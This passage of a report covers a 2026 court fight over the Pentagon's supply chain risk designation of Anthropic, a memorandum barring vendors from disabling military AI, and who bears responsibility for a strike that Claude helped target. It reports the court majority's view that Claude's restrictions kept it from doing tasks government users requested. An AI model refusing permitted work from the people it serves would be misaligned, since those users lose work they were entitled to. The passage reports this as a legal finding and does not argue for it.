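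The Pentagon argues that a supplier's limits could stop software from working during an operation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority said restrictions in Claude had already kept it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that Congress had meant the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions.

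In August, a judge in San Francisco had ruled against the government on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company was considering an appeal to the full court in Washington.

Trump's June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable military AI, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

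Neither side's terms would have prevented the tanker strike. Anthropic objected to weapons that act without a person, but Claude was already helping people choose targets in Maven. The dispute does affect who should answer for a strike. If a supplier may not restrict how the government uses its software, the government takes on more of the responsibility for that use. The supplier still has to answer for faults it knew about and did not disclose.
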